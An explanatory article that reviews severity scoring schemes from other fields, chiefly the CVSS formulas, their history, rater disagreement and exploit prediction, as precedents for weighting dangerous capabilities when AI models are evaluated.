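# Severity scoring systems from other fields as precedents for weighting AI capabilities

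## What a severity score is and why AI evaluators want one

A severity score is a level or number for how bad something is, on a scale its users agreed on in advance. Security teams score software flaws this way. Regulators sort chemicals by how poisonous they are, and laboratories sort viruses and bacteria by the danger they pose to staff and the public. The main benefit is triage, because a company with thousands of unfixed software flaws cannot study each of them but can start with the most severe.

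People who test AI systems have a similar problem. An evaluator, who may work for the developer or for a government institute, runs a new model on hundreds of tasks, such as summarising a contract, fixing a bug, breaking into a company's network, or working out why a virus culture failed to grow. A plain average weights every task equally, so a model that got worse at contracts and better at break-ins could score the same as its predecessor. The evaluator would rather have a single summary score that gives dangerous abilities more weight.

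Article 55 of the EU's AI Act adds some pressure by requiring providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning effects that can spread across a whole society, to test those models and to assess and reduce the risks. But the law does not specify which tests would count as meaningful evidence, as Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*.

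Most existing tests do not grade danger. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. In 79% of them, the main or only result was a pass/fail rate. Just 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels, such as prior research or an industry standard. The other 22 relied on their authors' judgment or a language model's labels, or stated no basis. Yu and colleagues want better-grounded scales and cite some from older fields as examples to follow, including the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for software flaws and the Abbreviated Injury Scale in trauma medicine.

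### One number from many tasks

The obvious summary is a weighted sum:

*S* = Σ *w*(*i*) × *p*(*i*)

Here *p*(*i*) is the model's success rate on task *i*, between 0 and 1, and *w*(*i*) is the task's weight, or how much it counts toward the total. Measuring *p*(*i*) takes work, but evaluators broadly know how to do it; the dispute is over how to set *w*(*i*).

*Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers* (Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs, 2025) describes the same dispute among air-pollution officials decades ago. The simplest pollution index adds up the mass of everything emitted, and by that measure carbon monoxide made up more than half of American air pollution. Yet a gram of carbon monoxide does far less harm than a gram of nitrogen dioxide. Pindex, which the San Francisco Bay Area introduced in the 1960s, therefore divided each pollutant's mass by a tolerance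 level, the level at which experts expected harm to begin. This reduced carbon monoxide's share of the same emissions to just over 2%.

Pindex took its weights from health standards, but AI has few equivalent standards, so evaluators improvise. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security test for AI agents, adds up separate scores using fixed weights. When the user's own request is malicious, the score for whether harm followed has a weight of 0.7, and the score for whether the agent recognised the danger has a weight of 0.3. The stated reason is that the harm score checks directly for harmful consequences. That is a good reason to give it more weight, but it doesn't explain why the weight should be 0.7 rather than 0.6 or 0.95.

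Emmerson and colleagues let the reader choose the weight instead. Their public dashboard rates 18 models and combines a safety score *s* with a general capability score *c* as *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*, where the reader sets *w* with a slider. At 0 the grade depends only on the model's behaviour, and at 1 it depends only on capability, with more capable models graded worse. Moving the slider can reorder the models substantially. This openly shows how much depends on the weight, but a regulator who needs an answer still has to choose a value for it.

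### Hazard, exposure, risk, severity and uplift

Part of the trouble is that "dangerous" covers several different things. Consider a bottle of drain cleaner in a kitchen.

The bottle is a hazard because it can burn skin or a throat, however unlikely that is. OPSS, the British government's office for product safety, defines a hazard in its 2021 risk lexicon as "a potential source of harm". Exposure is contact between the hazard and whatever it could harm, such as a toddler who gets hold of the bottle. Risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm in given circumstances. The same bottle poses a small risk on a high shelf in a childless flat but a large one on a nursery floor.

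Severity is only the part of risk that describes how bad a harm would be, and it depends on the scenario. The EU product-safety guidelines that OPSS cites use four severity categories, which depend partly on whether the victim can recover. The same liquid could cause a splash that only needs rinsing or a permanently scarred throat, and these two injuries would be rated very differently.

Uplift is what an AI system lets a person do beyond what other available tools allow. Similarly, a step stool left in the kitchen adds little if a toddler could already reach the shelf by climbing on a chair, but much more if there was no other way up. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring uplift as the performance of people with the AI divided by the performance of people who have only ordinary tools such as web search. A ratio of 1 means no gain, and a ratio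 of 5 means people performed five times as well with the AI.

When people cannot do the task at all without the AI, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a flag that calls for the closest scrutiny. This is reasonable, but an infinite value doesn't work in a weighted sum. The ratio also doesn't show the starting probability. A toddler whose chance of reaching the shelf rises from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 gets the same fivefold uplift as one whose chance rises from 1 in 10 to 5 in 10.

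Organisations use the word "uplift" differently, so two reports of "high uplift" may describe different quantities. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, describes uplift studies as comparisons with a "status quo", which is close to the meaning above. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects other usages. The research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI institute focuses on what bad actors could do. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, it means the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison.

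In the weighted sum, *p*(*i*) records what the model can do, so it measures hazard but not exposure. For tests of harmful requests, Yu and colleagues suggest accounting for exposure by multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests in real use. In the chat logs they drew on, requests for sexual content were more than a hundred times as common as requests about self-harm, so equal refusal rates would imply very unequal exposure.

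Whoever sets the weights has to decide whether to include exposure. Weights based on severity alone can stay fixed for years, but the total describes hazard, not risk. Weights that include exposure have to change whenever the model reaches new users or gains new tools. Mixing the two kinds in one list is probably the easiest mistake to make, and it would be hard to spot afterwards.

### What kind of number a weight has to be

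*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts scales by what people can do with their numbers. Three of its types matter here.

An ordinal scale ranks items without measuring the distances between them, as in Stevens's example of mineral hardness. A list that puts dish soap at 1, bleach at 2 and drain cleaner at 3 is also ordinal. A parent could use it to decide which bottle to lock away first, and the numbers 1, 10 and 500 would work just as well. An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, as with temperature in Celsius. A ratio scale, such as volume, also has a true zero, which is necessary for "twice as much" to be meaningful.

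Roberts and colleagues give a test for catching errors. A statement is meaningful only if switching to another acceptable version of the scale doesn't change whether it is true. "80 degrees is twice 40 degrees" fails because it is true in Fahrenheit but not in Celsius, where the same temperatures are about 26.7 and 4.4. Comparing the averages of ordinal ratings also fails, although comparing medians passes.

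The same test shows that a weighted sum needs weights on a ratio scale, with a true zero and meaningful ratios. Multiplying every weight by the same positive constant multiplies every model's total by that constant, so the ranking stays the same. Equal steps between weights are not enough, because adding a positive constant *c* to every weight raises each model's total by *c* times the sum of its success rates. A model that succeeds at many tasks, whatever their severity, gains the most and can overtake one that succeeds at fewer but more severe tasks. Ordinal weights are even less suitable, since any relabelling that keeps the order is allowed and different relabellings can put different models first.

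Munda and Nardo (2005) show in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* that the ratio between two weights in a weighted sum can only be a rate of exchange. If a network break-in has weight 10 and a phishing email has weight 1, the evaluator is counting ten points of success at phishing as equal to one point at break-ins. Most people who assign weights believe they are expressing importance, a practice Munda and Nardo call indefensible on theoretical grounds. If *S* stands for danger, a harmless task such as summarising contracts must have a weight of exactly zero, because otherwise enough success at harmless tasks would add as much to the total as the ability to build a weapon.

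Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *FUSE* that an evaluator should not add measures of dangerous capability together. Their three measures have different units, so they report a profile and compare models on each measure separately. This avoids a meaningless sum, but it leaves the weighing to whoever uses the profile to make a decision, and that person may do it worse than the evaluator would.

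Stevens thought that banning averages of ordinal scores would probably serve no good purpose, since they often lead to fruitful results, and that the error depends on how unequal the steps are. Averaging is reasonable for exam grades but poorly suited to danger, because the step from a defaced website to a pandemic is far larger than the step from a nuisance email to a defaced website.

Some AI work already does arithmetic on severity ratings. *CAPSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents that act in the physical world, had two language models rate hazards from 1 to 10, averaged the ratings and grouped the averages into four levels. The two models ranked the hazards almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.94), and human judges agreed with the levels in 28 of 30 paired comparisons. These checks show agreement about the order of the hazards, but they don't test whether an 8 is twice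 as bad as a 4.

### Four schemes with a track record

Four scoring schemes from other fields have been through decades of use, and each had to get from evidence to a level somehow.

| Scheme | What it scores | Evidence | Form of the output | Decision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | A flaw in software or hardware | An analyst's answers to fixed questions about how an attack works and what it damages | A number from 0 to 10, with named bands | Which flaws to fix first |
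| Chemical hazard classes | A substance or mixture | For acute poisoning, mainly the LD50, the dose that kills half of the test animals | A category, with 1 the most toxic | Labels, packaging, storage and transport |
| Pathogen risk groups | A microorganism | Expert judgment of how ill it makes people, how it spreads and whether treatment exists | A group from 1 to 4, with 4 the most dangerous | The starting point for laboratory precautions |
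| Technology readiness levels | A technology | Demonstrations, from first principles up to use in the field | A level from 1 to 9, with 9 the most mature | Whether to fund a technology or rely on it |

Chemical category 1 is the worst, while pathogen group 1 is the mildest. This causes no confusion in practice because the numbers only name positions in an order. CVSS is the exception because it converts verbal answers into numbers and calculates with them. MITRE's *Common Weakness Scoring System (CWSS)* (2014), a sister scheme for programming weaknesses, does the same. It converts "high" technical impact to 0.9 and "low" to 0.3, then multiplies the resulting subscores. An analyst who answers "unknown" enters 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 for "medium", so missing information can lower a weakness's score.

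Readiness levels, which NASA devised for space technology, measure how mature a technology is, not how dangerous it is, so a bicycle lamp gets the top level, 9. They are still a useful precedent. Each level requires a particular kind of evidence, and AI evaluators worry about the same gap between a laboratory demonstration and reliable use in the field, because a model may pass a test in a sandbox and fail outside it. Agencies have also long tied funding to the levels, so there is a record of how people behave when their budget depends on a grade. Some AI schemes already combine maturity and severity. *AgentStripes* (2026), a maturity model for AI agents, also gives each capability a high, medium or low severity.

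### Four tests for any scheme

If two trained people give the same flaw or the same virus different scores, the scores partly reflect who assigned them. But agreement alone does little to show that a score is right, because two language models trained on much the same text can make the same mistakes.

One way to test severity scores is to compare them with what happened later. High-scoring software flaws should be the ones that attackers go on to use, and a chemical in a severe class should poison people at lower doses than one in a mild class. But this test can mislead because people act on the scores, which changes the outcome. If every company fixes the top-scoring flaws within a week, those flaws will do little damage and the scores will look wrong.

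Checking whether a score's arithmetic is sound means looking at scale types and also at rules that defeat their own purpose. *AgentStripes* version 1.1.0 let practices it classed as not yet common raise an agent's score but never lower it. Three of these practices were high-severity, so an agent could lack a basic protection such as least privilege (giving a program only the access it needs) without losing points. Version 1.2.0 counts those three normally.

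A score can change people's behavior once it has consequences. Yu and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people aim at it. A developer whose release date depends on *S* has a reason to train for the test and to dispute the weights. Saisana and Tarantola (2002), who reviewed composite indicators for the European Commission, warned that the choice of weights could become a target of political challenge. Readers may also be unsure of a score's limits. When Emmerson and colleagues surveyed 21 people who had tried their dashboard, 20 reported that they understood what the score represented, but only 10 reported that they understood what it did not represent.

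## How the Common Vulnerability Scoring System computes a score

CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws, belongs to FIRST, a US non-profit that supports teams who respond to computer break-ins. Version 4.0 came out in 2023, but version 3.1, from 2019, is the better place to start because anyone can work through its formula with a calculator.

The system has three groups of questions. The base group covers the features of a flaw that stay constant over time and across users, and it produces the base score. The temporal group covers things that change over time, such as whether attack code is in circulation. The environmental group covers one organisation's own systems. FIRST recommends using all three, but vendors typically publish only the base score. The temporal answers can only lower a score, and not by much. A 9.8 flaw with no known attack code, an official fix and a doubtful report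 still gets 7.8.

### The eight base metrics

An analyst answers eight base questions, which FIRST calls metrics. Four are about how easy the flaw is to exploit, and three are about the damage. The eighth, scope, is whether the damage can cross a security boundary, for example when an attacker breaks out of a sandbox (a sealed-off area for running untrusted programs) and reaches the rest of the machine.

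| Metric | What the analyst decides | Permitted values and their constants |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker has to get | Network 0.85; adjacent, such as the same local network, 0.62; local 0.55; physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low 0.77; high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85; low 0.62; high 0.27 (if scope changes, low 0.68 and high 0.5) |
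| User interaction | Whether someone else has to act, for instance by opening a file | None 0.85; required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the damage can cross a security boundary | Unchanged or changed (no constant, but it selects the equations) |
| Confidentiality | How much protected information leaks | High 0.56; low 0.22; none 0 |
| Integrity | How much the attacker can tamper with | High 0.56; low 0.22; none 0 |
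| Availability | How much of the service the attacker can shut down | High 0.56; low 0.22; none 0 |

The analyst assumes a reasonable worst case and an attacker who already knows the system well. FIRST gives network attacks the largest constant because more people can attempt them than can physically access the machine. That is a judgment about exposure, so the base score doesn't measure only severity, although FIRST describes it as a measure of severity.

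### From eight answers to one number

When scope is unchanged, the formula has four steps:

1. Damage = 1 − (1 − Confidentiality) × (1 − Integrity) × (1 − Availability)
2. Impact = 6.42 × Damage
3. Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack vector × Attack complexity × Privileges required × User interaction
4. Base score = Impact + Exploitability, with a cap at 10, rounded up to one decimal place

If impact is zero, the score is zero, however easy the attack. The rounding always goes upward, so 4.02 becomes 4.1.

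Suppose a flaw in a web server lets anyone on the internet take complete control of the server, without a password and without tricking anyone into clicking something. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability as "high" for all three.

- Damage = 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.9148
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887
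- Total = 9.760, which rounds up to **9.8**

Now suppose the attacker can read everything on the server but can't change anything or shut it down. Exploitability stays the same.

- Damage = 1 − 0.44 × 1 × 1 = 0.56
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595
- Total = 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, which rounds up to **7.5**

The first total loss adds 3.60 points, but the second adds only 1.58 and the third 0.70. The formula uses the same constants for all three kinds of loss, so a flaw that leaks every customer record and one that just takes the website offline both score 7.5.

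Because the formula adds impact to exploitability, a flaw that rates very low on one can still get a medium score if it rates high on the other. A flaw that would cause total loss scores 6.0 even if exploiting it requires physical access, administrator rights, awkward conditions and a victim's help. The easiest possible attack with the slightest possible damage scores 5.3.

A change of scope affects the score in three places. It raises two of the constants for privileges, multiplies the final total by 1.08, and replaces the impact equation with this one:

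Impact = 7.52 × (Damage − 0.029) − 3.25 × (Damage − 0.02)^15

The 15th-power term usually has little effect. It subtracts about 0.0003 when the attacker compromises only confidentiality, and about 0.61 when the attacker compromises confidentiality, integrity and availability. With changed scope, the score for the read-only flaw rises from 7.5 to 8.6, and the score for the complete takeover comes to 10.73, which the formula caps at 10.0.

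### Many combinations, few scores

The possible answers give 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 2,592 combinations, while a scale from 0.0 to 10.0 in tenths has only 101 values. The 96 combinations that involve no damage score zero, and the lowest score among the other 2,496 is 1.6, so the values from 0.1 to 1.5 are never used.

The combinations' scores cluster around the middle of the scale in a rough bell shape. Forty-seven combinations score 7.5, and only one scores 9.8. The seven that score 10.0 have uncapped totals between 10.4 and 10.7, so the cap hides some real differences in damage.

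This shape comes from the constants and doesn't reflect how common each kind of flaw is. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, counted 73,446 scored flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database and found that 66 combinations covered 90% of them. The most common combination, which produced the 9.8 in the first example, accounted for 9,979 flaws, or nearly 14% of the total. The read-only flaw and its two counterparts, which affect only integrity or only availability, made up another 12%, all scored at 7.5.

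Tied scores make triage harder. If a company had 500 unfixed flaws with base scores distributed as they are in the database, about 68 would score 9.8, and the company couldn't use the base score to decide which of those to fix first.

### Where the constants came from

A US government advisory council commissioned the first version in 2003, and FIRST released it in 2005. *CVSS-SIG Version 2 History* (Reid, Mell and Scarfone, 2007) reports that it had not gone through broad peer review and that its faults appeared once people started using it. Scores clustered around a few values. Flaws that caused a total loss of one kind, and that analysts considered serious, could score as low as 2.3. The temporal adjustment also lowered the score of a flaw that a worm was already exploiting if the worm had been hard to write, although that made no difference to the victims.

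For version 2, the maintainers' working group began by describing in words which kinds of flaws should rank above others. One rule ranked any flaw that caused a total loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability above any flaw that didn't, except one that caused a partial loss of all three. Another gave confidentiality and integrity somewhat more weight than availability, because nobody can take back stolen data but a service usually recovers.

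James Yen, a statistician at NIST, the US standards institute, then chose the numbers by fitting a curve to a list of target scores: 10 for total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, 7 for total loss of one, and 3 for partial loss of one. Yen wrote that there was probably a way to optimise the fit numerically, but used trial and error and arrived at 0.66 for a complete loss and 0.275 for a partial one. With these constants, the curve gave 10, 6.87 and 2.86, close to the targets. Version 3.1 still uses the same form of equation for damage. Neither Yen's draft nor version 3.1 follows the rule about availability, since both give all three losses the same constants.

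The balance between damage and ease of attack has even less documented justification. In version 1, the damage answers could change the score by up to 10 points and the difficulty answers by up to 7.48, a split of about 57 to 43. The group adopted 60 to 40 for version 2, and the only reason Reid and colleagues give is that it was close to the old split. A later draft tried 50 to 50. In version 3.1, with scope unchanged, the largest possible impact is 5.87 and the largest possible exploitability is 3.89, which is about 60 to 40 again. This balance is the rate of exchange that Munda and Nardo warned about, and the record contains no argument about how much ease of attack should make up for a given amount of damage.

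The group built version 3 more systematically in 2014 and 2015. According to Mell and colleagues, members recorded the eight answers for each flaw in a set of real ones and labelled it with a severity level. The group then hired mathematicians from Deloitte to find an equation that would put every labelled flaw in the right score band. They found none that did. FIRST explains that correcting one misfit tended to create worse ones elsewhere, so the group agreed to accept scores up to 0.5 points outside their proper band. The group did not publish the data outsiders would need to repeat the exercise.

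### The Carnegie Mellon objection

In 2018 Jonathan Spring and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute argued in *Towards Improving CVSS* that nobody had justified the formula. One of the five, Manion, was a CVSS contributor and a member of the maintainers' group, according to Manion's 2017 talk *Desperately Seeking Severity*.

Spring and colleagues objected that CVSS does arithmetic on ordinal categories. It assigns 0.77 to "low" attack complexity and 0.44 to "high", then multiplies that value by the constants for privileges and user interaction, as if all of them measured quantities on a common scale. They wanted some empirical or theoretical evidence that this kind of arithmetic gave a sensible answer at all, whatever the exact constants. In a 2021 follow-up, they likened it to claiming that "faster + fastest = 6".

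They also objected that too many organisations treat the base score as a measure of the risk they face, as TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* reported.

### NIST's reply

The main reply is the 2022 study by Mell and colleagues, published as NIST IR 8409. Spring, the leading critic, is its second author. The study checks whether the equation's scores agree with what the maintainers believe, without trying to justify each step of the equation.

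Twelve experts from the maintainers' group, Spring among them, ranked the 66 combinations that cover 90% of recorded flaws. Software showed them two combinations at a time, and they compared the pair by choosing "much less", "less", "equal", "greater" or "much greater". Mell and colleagues told them to use their own judgment and ignore the existing scores. The ranking took three and a half hours on average.

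On average, two experts gave different answers for 22.5% of pairs and opposite answers for 14.4%. One expert ranked the whole list backwards, and the researchers corrected this. Another finished in 43 minutes and offered to do it again more carefully. The second attempt took 48 minutes and differed from the first on 27.9% of pairs.

A voting procedure merged the twelve rankings into one, treating evenly split votes as ties. The researchers then looked for a set of scores that matched the merged ranking while staying as close as possible to the real CVSS scores. The average gap between the two sets of scores was 0.13 points, and the largest was 0.40. CVSS put 65 of the 66 combinations in the correct severity band. It scored the other one 6.8, or "medium", while the experts' ranking put it at 7.2, or "high". The CVSS score was 0.2 points below the "high" band, well within the 0.5 points that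 FIRST allows.

The formula ranks common kinds of flaw much as its maintainers would after some hours of thought, which is a good result and better than its history suggests. Merging the experts' rankings probably helped, since individual experts were clearly erratic and the measured error fell as the researchers included more of them.

But the test mainly checked the order of the scores. A very different set of numbers in the same order would have passed about as well, provided it kept a minimum gap wherever the experts had answered "much greater". So the result doesn't show that the step from 7.5 to 9.8 is the right size, or how many 5s are equivalent to one 9.8. Mell and colleagues agree that arithmetic on ordinal categories is invalid in most cases, and they defend the scores only as a way to rank flaws. A ranking is enough for deciding what to fix first, but it doesn't justify averaging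 the scores or using them as weights.

The study also left 2,430 damaging combinations untested. These are rare in the database, but an equation fitted to familiar cases may score them inaccurately. The experts maintain CVSS, so agreement with them can't show that they are right about which flaws do the most harm; that would require data on real attacks.

### Version 4.0 ranks first and calculates later

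The new version largely abandons the old equation. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) describes a procedure that starts with expert comparisons and turns them into numbers at the end. With the threat and environmental questions included, version 4.0 allows about 15 million combinations of answers, far too many for anyone to rank. The working group therefore sorted them into 270 sets of roughly equal severity, called MacroVectors, using six features:

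- how easily an attacker can reach the flaw (three levels)
- whether the attack has to overcome defences or special conditions (two levels)
- damage to the flawed system (three levels)
- damage to other systems (three levels)
- whether attackers already use the flaw or have code for it (three levels)
- whether the damage hits something the user especially needs to protect (two levels)

The two features that concern damage to the flawed system and the user's own needs overlap, so together they allow five combinations instead of six. The total number of combinations across all the features is 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 270.

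Experts compared representatives of these sets, and the group calculated an order from their answers. Experts then decided where in that order "medium" should end and "high" begin, aiming to stay compatible with version 3. Finally, the group fitted the sets in each band into that band's range of scores, such as 7.0 to 8.9 for "high". The result is a lookup table with one score per set.

Interpolation separates the flaws within a set. The worst combination gets the score from the table, and milder ones get a little less:

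Score = *T* − average of [(*T* − *B*) × steps ÷ depth]

*T* is the set's score in the table, and *B* is the score of the next lower set on a given feature. "Steps" is the number of single-level changes between the flaw and the worst case in its set, and "depth" is the largest possible number of such changes. The average covers only features that have a lower set and treats the two overlapping features as one.

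Suppose a set scores 8.0, and the next set down along each of five features scores 7.0. A flaw that is halfway down on one feature and at the top on the other four loses 0.5 points on the first and none on the rest. The average loss is 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.1 points, so the flaw scores 7.9.

In the earlier examples, the complete takeover and the read-only flaw differ only in damage to the flawed system, which puts them in different sets. The takeover gets its set's full score. The read-only flaw is three steps below the worst case in its set, so interpolation lowers its score. One step is for integrity, which drops from "low" to "none", and two are for availability, which drops from "high" to "low" to "none".

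This answers much of the Carnegie Mellon objection, since the order now comes from expert comparisons and not from multiplying constants. The interpolation still does some arithmetic on ordinal values, because it treats every step as equally large. FIRST intends these adjustments to be no bigger than the uncertainty in the experts' ranking, so the harm should be small. The digit after the decimal point still deserves little trust. CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon institute's own response centre, leaves the numbers out of its implementation, *CVSS v4*, and reports only the severity band.

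FIRST also tried to discourage misuse through labelling. A score from the base questions alone is now called CVSS-B, and the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) has a section headed "CVSS Base Score (CVSS-B) Measures Severity, not Risk". When a user supplies no threat information, version 4.0 scores the flaw as if attackers were already using it. This default is more cautious than the approach in the Common Weakness Scoring System (CWSS), where missing information can lower a score.

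### Scoring a kind of flaw before anyone finds one

CVSS can only score a specific flaw in a specific product, whereas CWSS scores weaknesses, the programming mistakes that may or may not turn out to be exploitable. CWSS is mainly used for fairly concrete cases, such as a suspicious line of code that an automated scanner has found. MITRE also describes "generalized" scoring, which it was developing separately, for ranking whole classes of mistake without reference to any product. Such a ranking might place buffer overflows (writing past the end of the memory a program has set aside) above memory leaks.

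The Common Weakness Scoring System (CWSS) uses 16 factors in three groups. The first group produces a subscore from 0 to 100 for the weakness. The second covers the barriers an attacker faces, and the third covers the setting. Each of these produces a subscore from 0 to 1, and the system multiplies all three subscores. Strong barriers can therefore bring the total close to zero, whereas in CVSS 3.1 a flaw that causes total loss never scores below 6.0. The factors include how likely an attacker is to discover the weakness and how common it is, so a CWSS score is closer to a measure of risk than a CVSS base score is. MITRE expects the scores to change often as information comes in.

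Generalized scoring, which rates a class of weakness without reference to a particular program, is the closest software security comes to scoring an AI capability. Someone who rates buffer overflows in general has no specific program to consider, and an evaluator who rates a model's ability to write attack code likewise has no specific victim, network or attacker. MITRE warns that the score for a class can differ greatly from the scores of individual weaknesses within it. Buffer overflows are serious as a class, but an individual one may matter little if no attacker can trigger it directly and the operating system limits the damage.

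## How well vulnerability scores have worked in practice

In its CVSS version 3.1 specification, FIRST expects software vendors, database analysts and security firms all to score flaws, and it intends a flaw's score to be the same whoever assigns it. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* with 196 people who used CVSS in their jobs.

### Raters disagree with each other and with themselves

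The participants had used CVSS for 6.5 years on average. In an online survey in the winter of 2020–21, each of them scored four security problems from short descriptions. The researchers focused on three of the eight base questions (attack vector, user interaction and scope) because experienced analysts had said these cause arguments.

One of the flaws let an attacker run code on a victim's computer through a malicious PDF opened in Adobe Acrobat. About 60% of raters called the attack local, because the faulty program opens a file on the victim's machine. The other 40% called it a network attack, because the file usually arrives by email or download. FIRST's published examples treat it as local, which gives a score of 7.8 instead of 8.8.

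Another flaw let an attacker plant malicious code on a web page, and the code would run in every visitor's browser. FIRST's guidance counts the visit as user interaction, but only 58% of raters scored it that way.

Raters had the most trouble with scope. On each of the five flaws where the researchers examined it, about 60% of raters chose "unchanged" and 40% chose "changed". Finn's coefficient, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely, was below 0.1 for all five. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." One of the flaws, which let an administrator inject commands into a database, scores 7.2 ("high") with scope unchanged and 9.1 ("critical") with scope changed. Version 4.0 drops the scope question.

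Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. People who looked at the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of the sample had never read them.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same problems again, mixed in with two new ones. Of these participants, 68% put at least one of the two repeated problems in a different severity band from the first time. The share was lower when counted by rating, with 51 of the 118 repeat ratings (43%) changing band. Of those, 27 went up and 24 went down, so the raters were inconsistent but had not become stricter or more lenient as a group.

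Disagreement across all published flaws is probably lower than in this survey, because Wunder and colleagues chose problems they expected to be contentious, and an analyst at work would usually know more about a flaw than a short description can convey. But the survey did not rely on obscure cases, since it included the top three types of weakness from a 2022 list of the most dangerous ones.

### Vendors against the national database

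Most organisations download scores for flaws instead of producing their own, traditionally from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Since 2016, a growing number of vendors and other organisations have published flaws with their own scores, and 458 organisations had permission to do so by mid-2025. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared these scores with the NVD's. Among 43,997 flaws scored by both the NVD and an outside organisation, the scores differed for 26,931, or 61%. The NVD often adds no score of its own, and if every such case counts as agreement, the share that differed falls to about 37%.

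There is no clear sign that vendors play down flaws in their own products, though they have an obvious reason to. After allowing for factors such as who scored first, vendors' scores were about 1.2 points higher, relative to the NVD's, than those of other outside scorers, and independent researchers' scores were about 1.1 points lower.

Some of the disagreement is legitimate. Zhang and colleagues took their results to the NVD and six of the outside organisations, and one explanation was that products differ in their default settings. A company that ships an operating system with extra protection switched on has good reason to give a flaw a lower score than the developers of the underlying code do. NVD analysts also said they may assume the worst case when a description leaves out key information.

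Other differences are harder to explain away. Within each of 159 groups of Microsoft flaws, the description, type of weakness and affected product were identical. Microsoft's own answers still varied within 75 of these groups, and the NVD's varied within 62. Vendors often write descriptions from templates, so identical text can hide real differences, but a customer reading the entries cannot tell whether it does.

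The inconsistency also affects anything built on the scores. A model trained to predict severity from one organisation's data can lose up to 40% of its accuracy on another's, because it has partly learned the first organisation's scoring habits. Zhang and colleagues find, however, that agreement has improved since 2025.

### Do attackers use the high-scoring flaws?

Disagreement over a few tenths of a point would matter less if high scores reliably pointed to the flaws that attackers go on to use. Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci checked this in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013). They used a case-control design, the method medical researchers use when they compare patients who have a disease with similar people who don't. The cases were flaws that the security company Symantec had seen attackers exploit. Allodi and Massacci drew random samples from larger lists, matched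 the samples to the exploited flaws' mix of CVSS sub-scores, and counted how many of the sampled flaws Symantec had on record. Their sample from the NVD came out like this:

| Version 2 score | Symantec had seen attacks | No recorded attack |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high (4.0 and above) | 48 | 912 |
| Low (below 4.0) | 4 | 285 |

A company that fixed every flaw scored medium or above would have fixed 48 of the 52 exploited flaws, or 92%. But it would have had to fix 77% of all the flaws in the sample, and attackers would have used only 5.0% of the flaws it fixed, compared with 4.2% if it had picked flaws at random. A medium or high score was therefore little evidence that attackers would use a flaw, although a low score was fairly good evidence that they would not.

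The score did somewhat better on flaws with published attack code. In that sample, attackers had used 12% of the flaws scored medium or high and 1% of those scored low.

Part of the difficulty is that attackers use so few flaws. Somewhere between 1.4% and 6% of published flaws have ever been exploited, depending on whose count is used. The security company VulnCheck lists 4,599 exploited flaws, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026). *Performance*, a page from Empirical Security, which sells attack forecasts, gives a figure of more than 19,000. The same company's *EPSS V5 Is Here* puts the number of published flaws at over 318,000.

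This is why a severity score can be accurate and still put repairs in a bad order. A company deciding what to fix wants to reduce its expected harm:

Expected harm = chance of an attack × harm if the attack happens

Severity measures only how much damage a flaw would do if attackers used it, not how likely they are to use it. Suppose one flaw would cost a company $1 million but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being how attackers get in this year, and another would cost $100,000 but has a 1 in 10 chance. A perfect severity score would rank the first flaw higher. But the expected losses are $100 and $10,000, so the company should fix the second flaw first.

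The base score includes ease of attack, but easy attacks aren't necessarily likely, because attackers also care about how many people run the software and whether someone has already published working code. When the likelihood of attack varies much more than the harm, likelihood mostly determines the right ranking.

### Forecasting attacks instead

FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the missing factor. Each day it gives every published flaw a probability that attackers will exploit it somewhere in the next 30 days. EPSS uses about 1,400 inputs, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet. The inputs include the vendor, the age of the flaw, words in its description, mentions online, any public attack code and the answers to the CVSS questions.

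A machine-learning model learns from past attacks how much weight to give each input. Empirical Security's *EPSS* contrasts this with the usual practice in security, where someone picks the factors that feel important, assigns each a weight and combines them with basic arithmetic. Learning the weights is possible here only because attacks on software are so common. The model's builders observe exploitation of around 12,000 different flaws every month.

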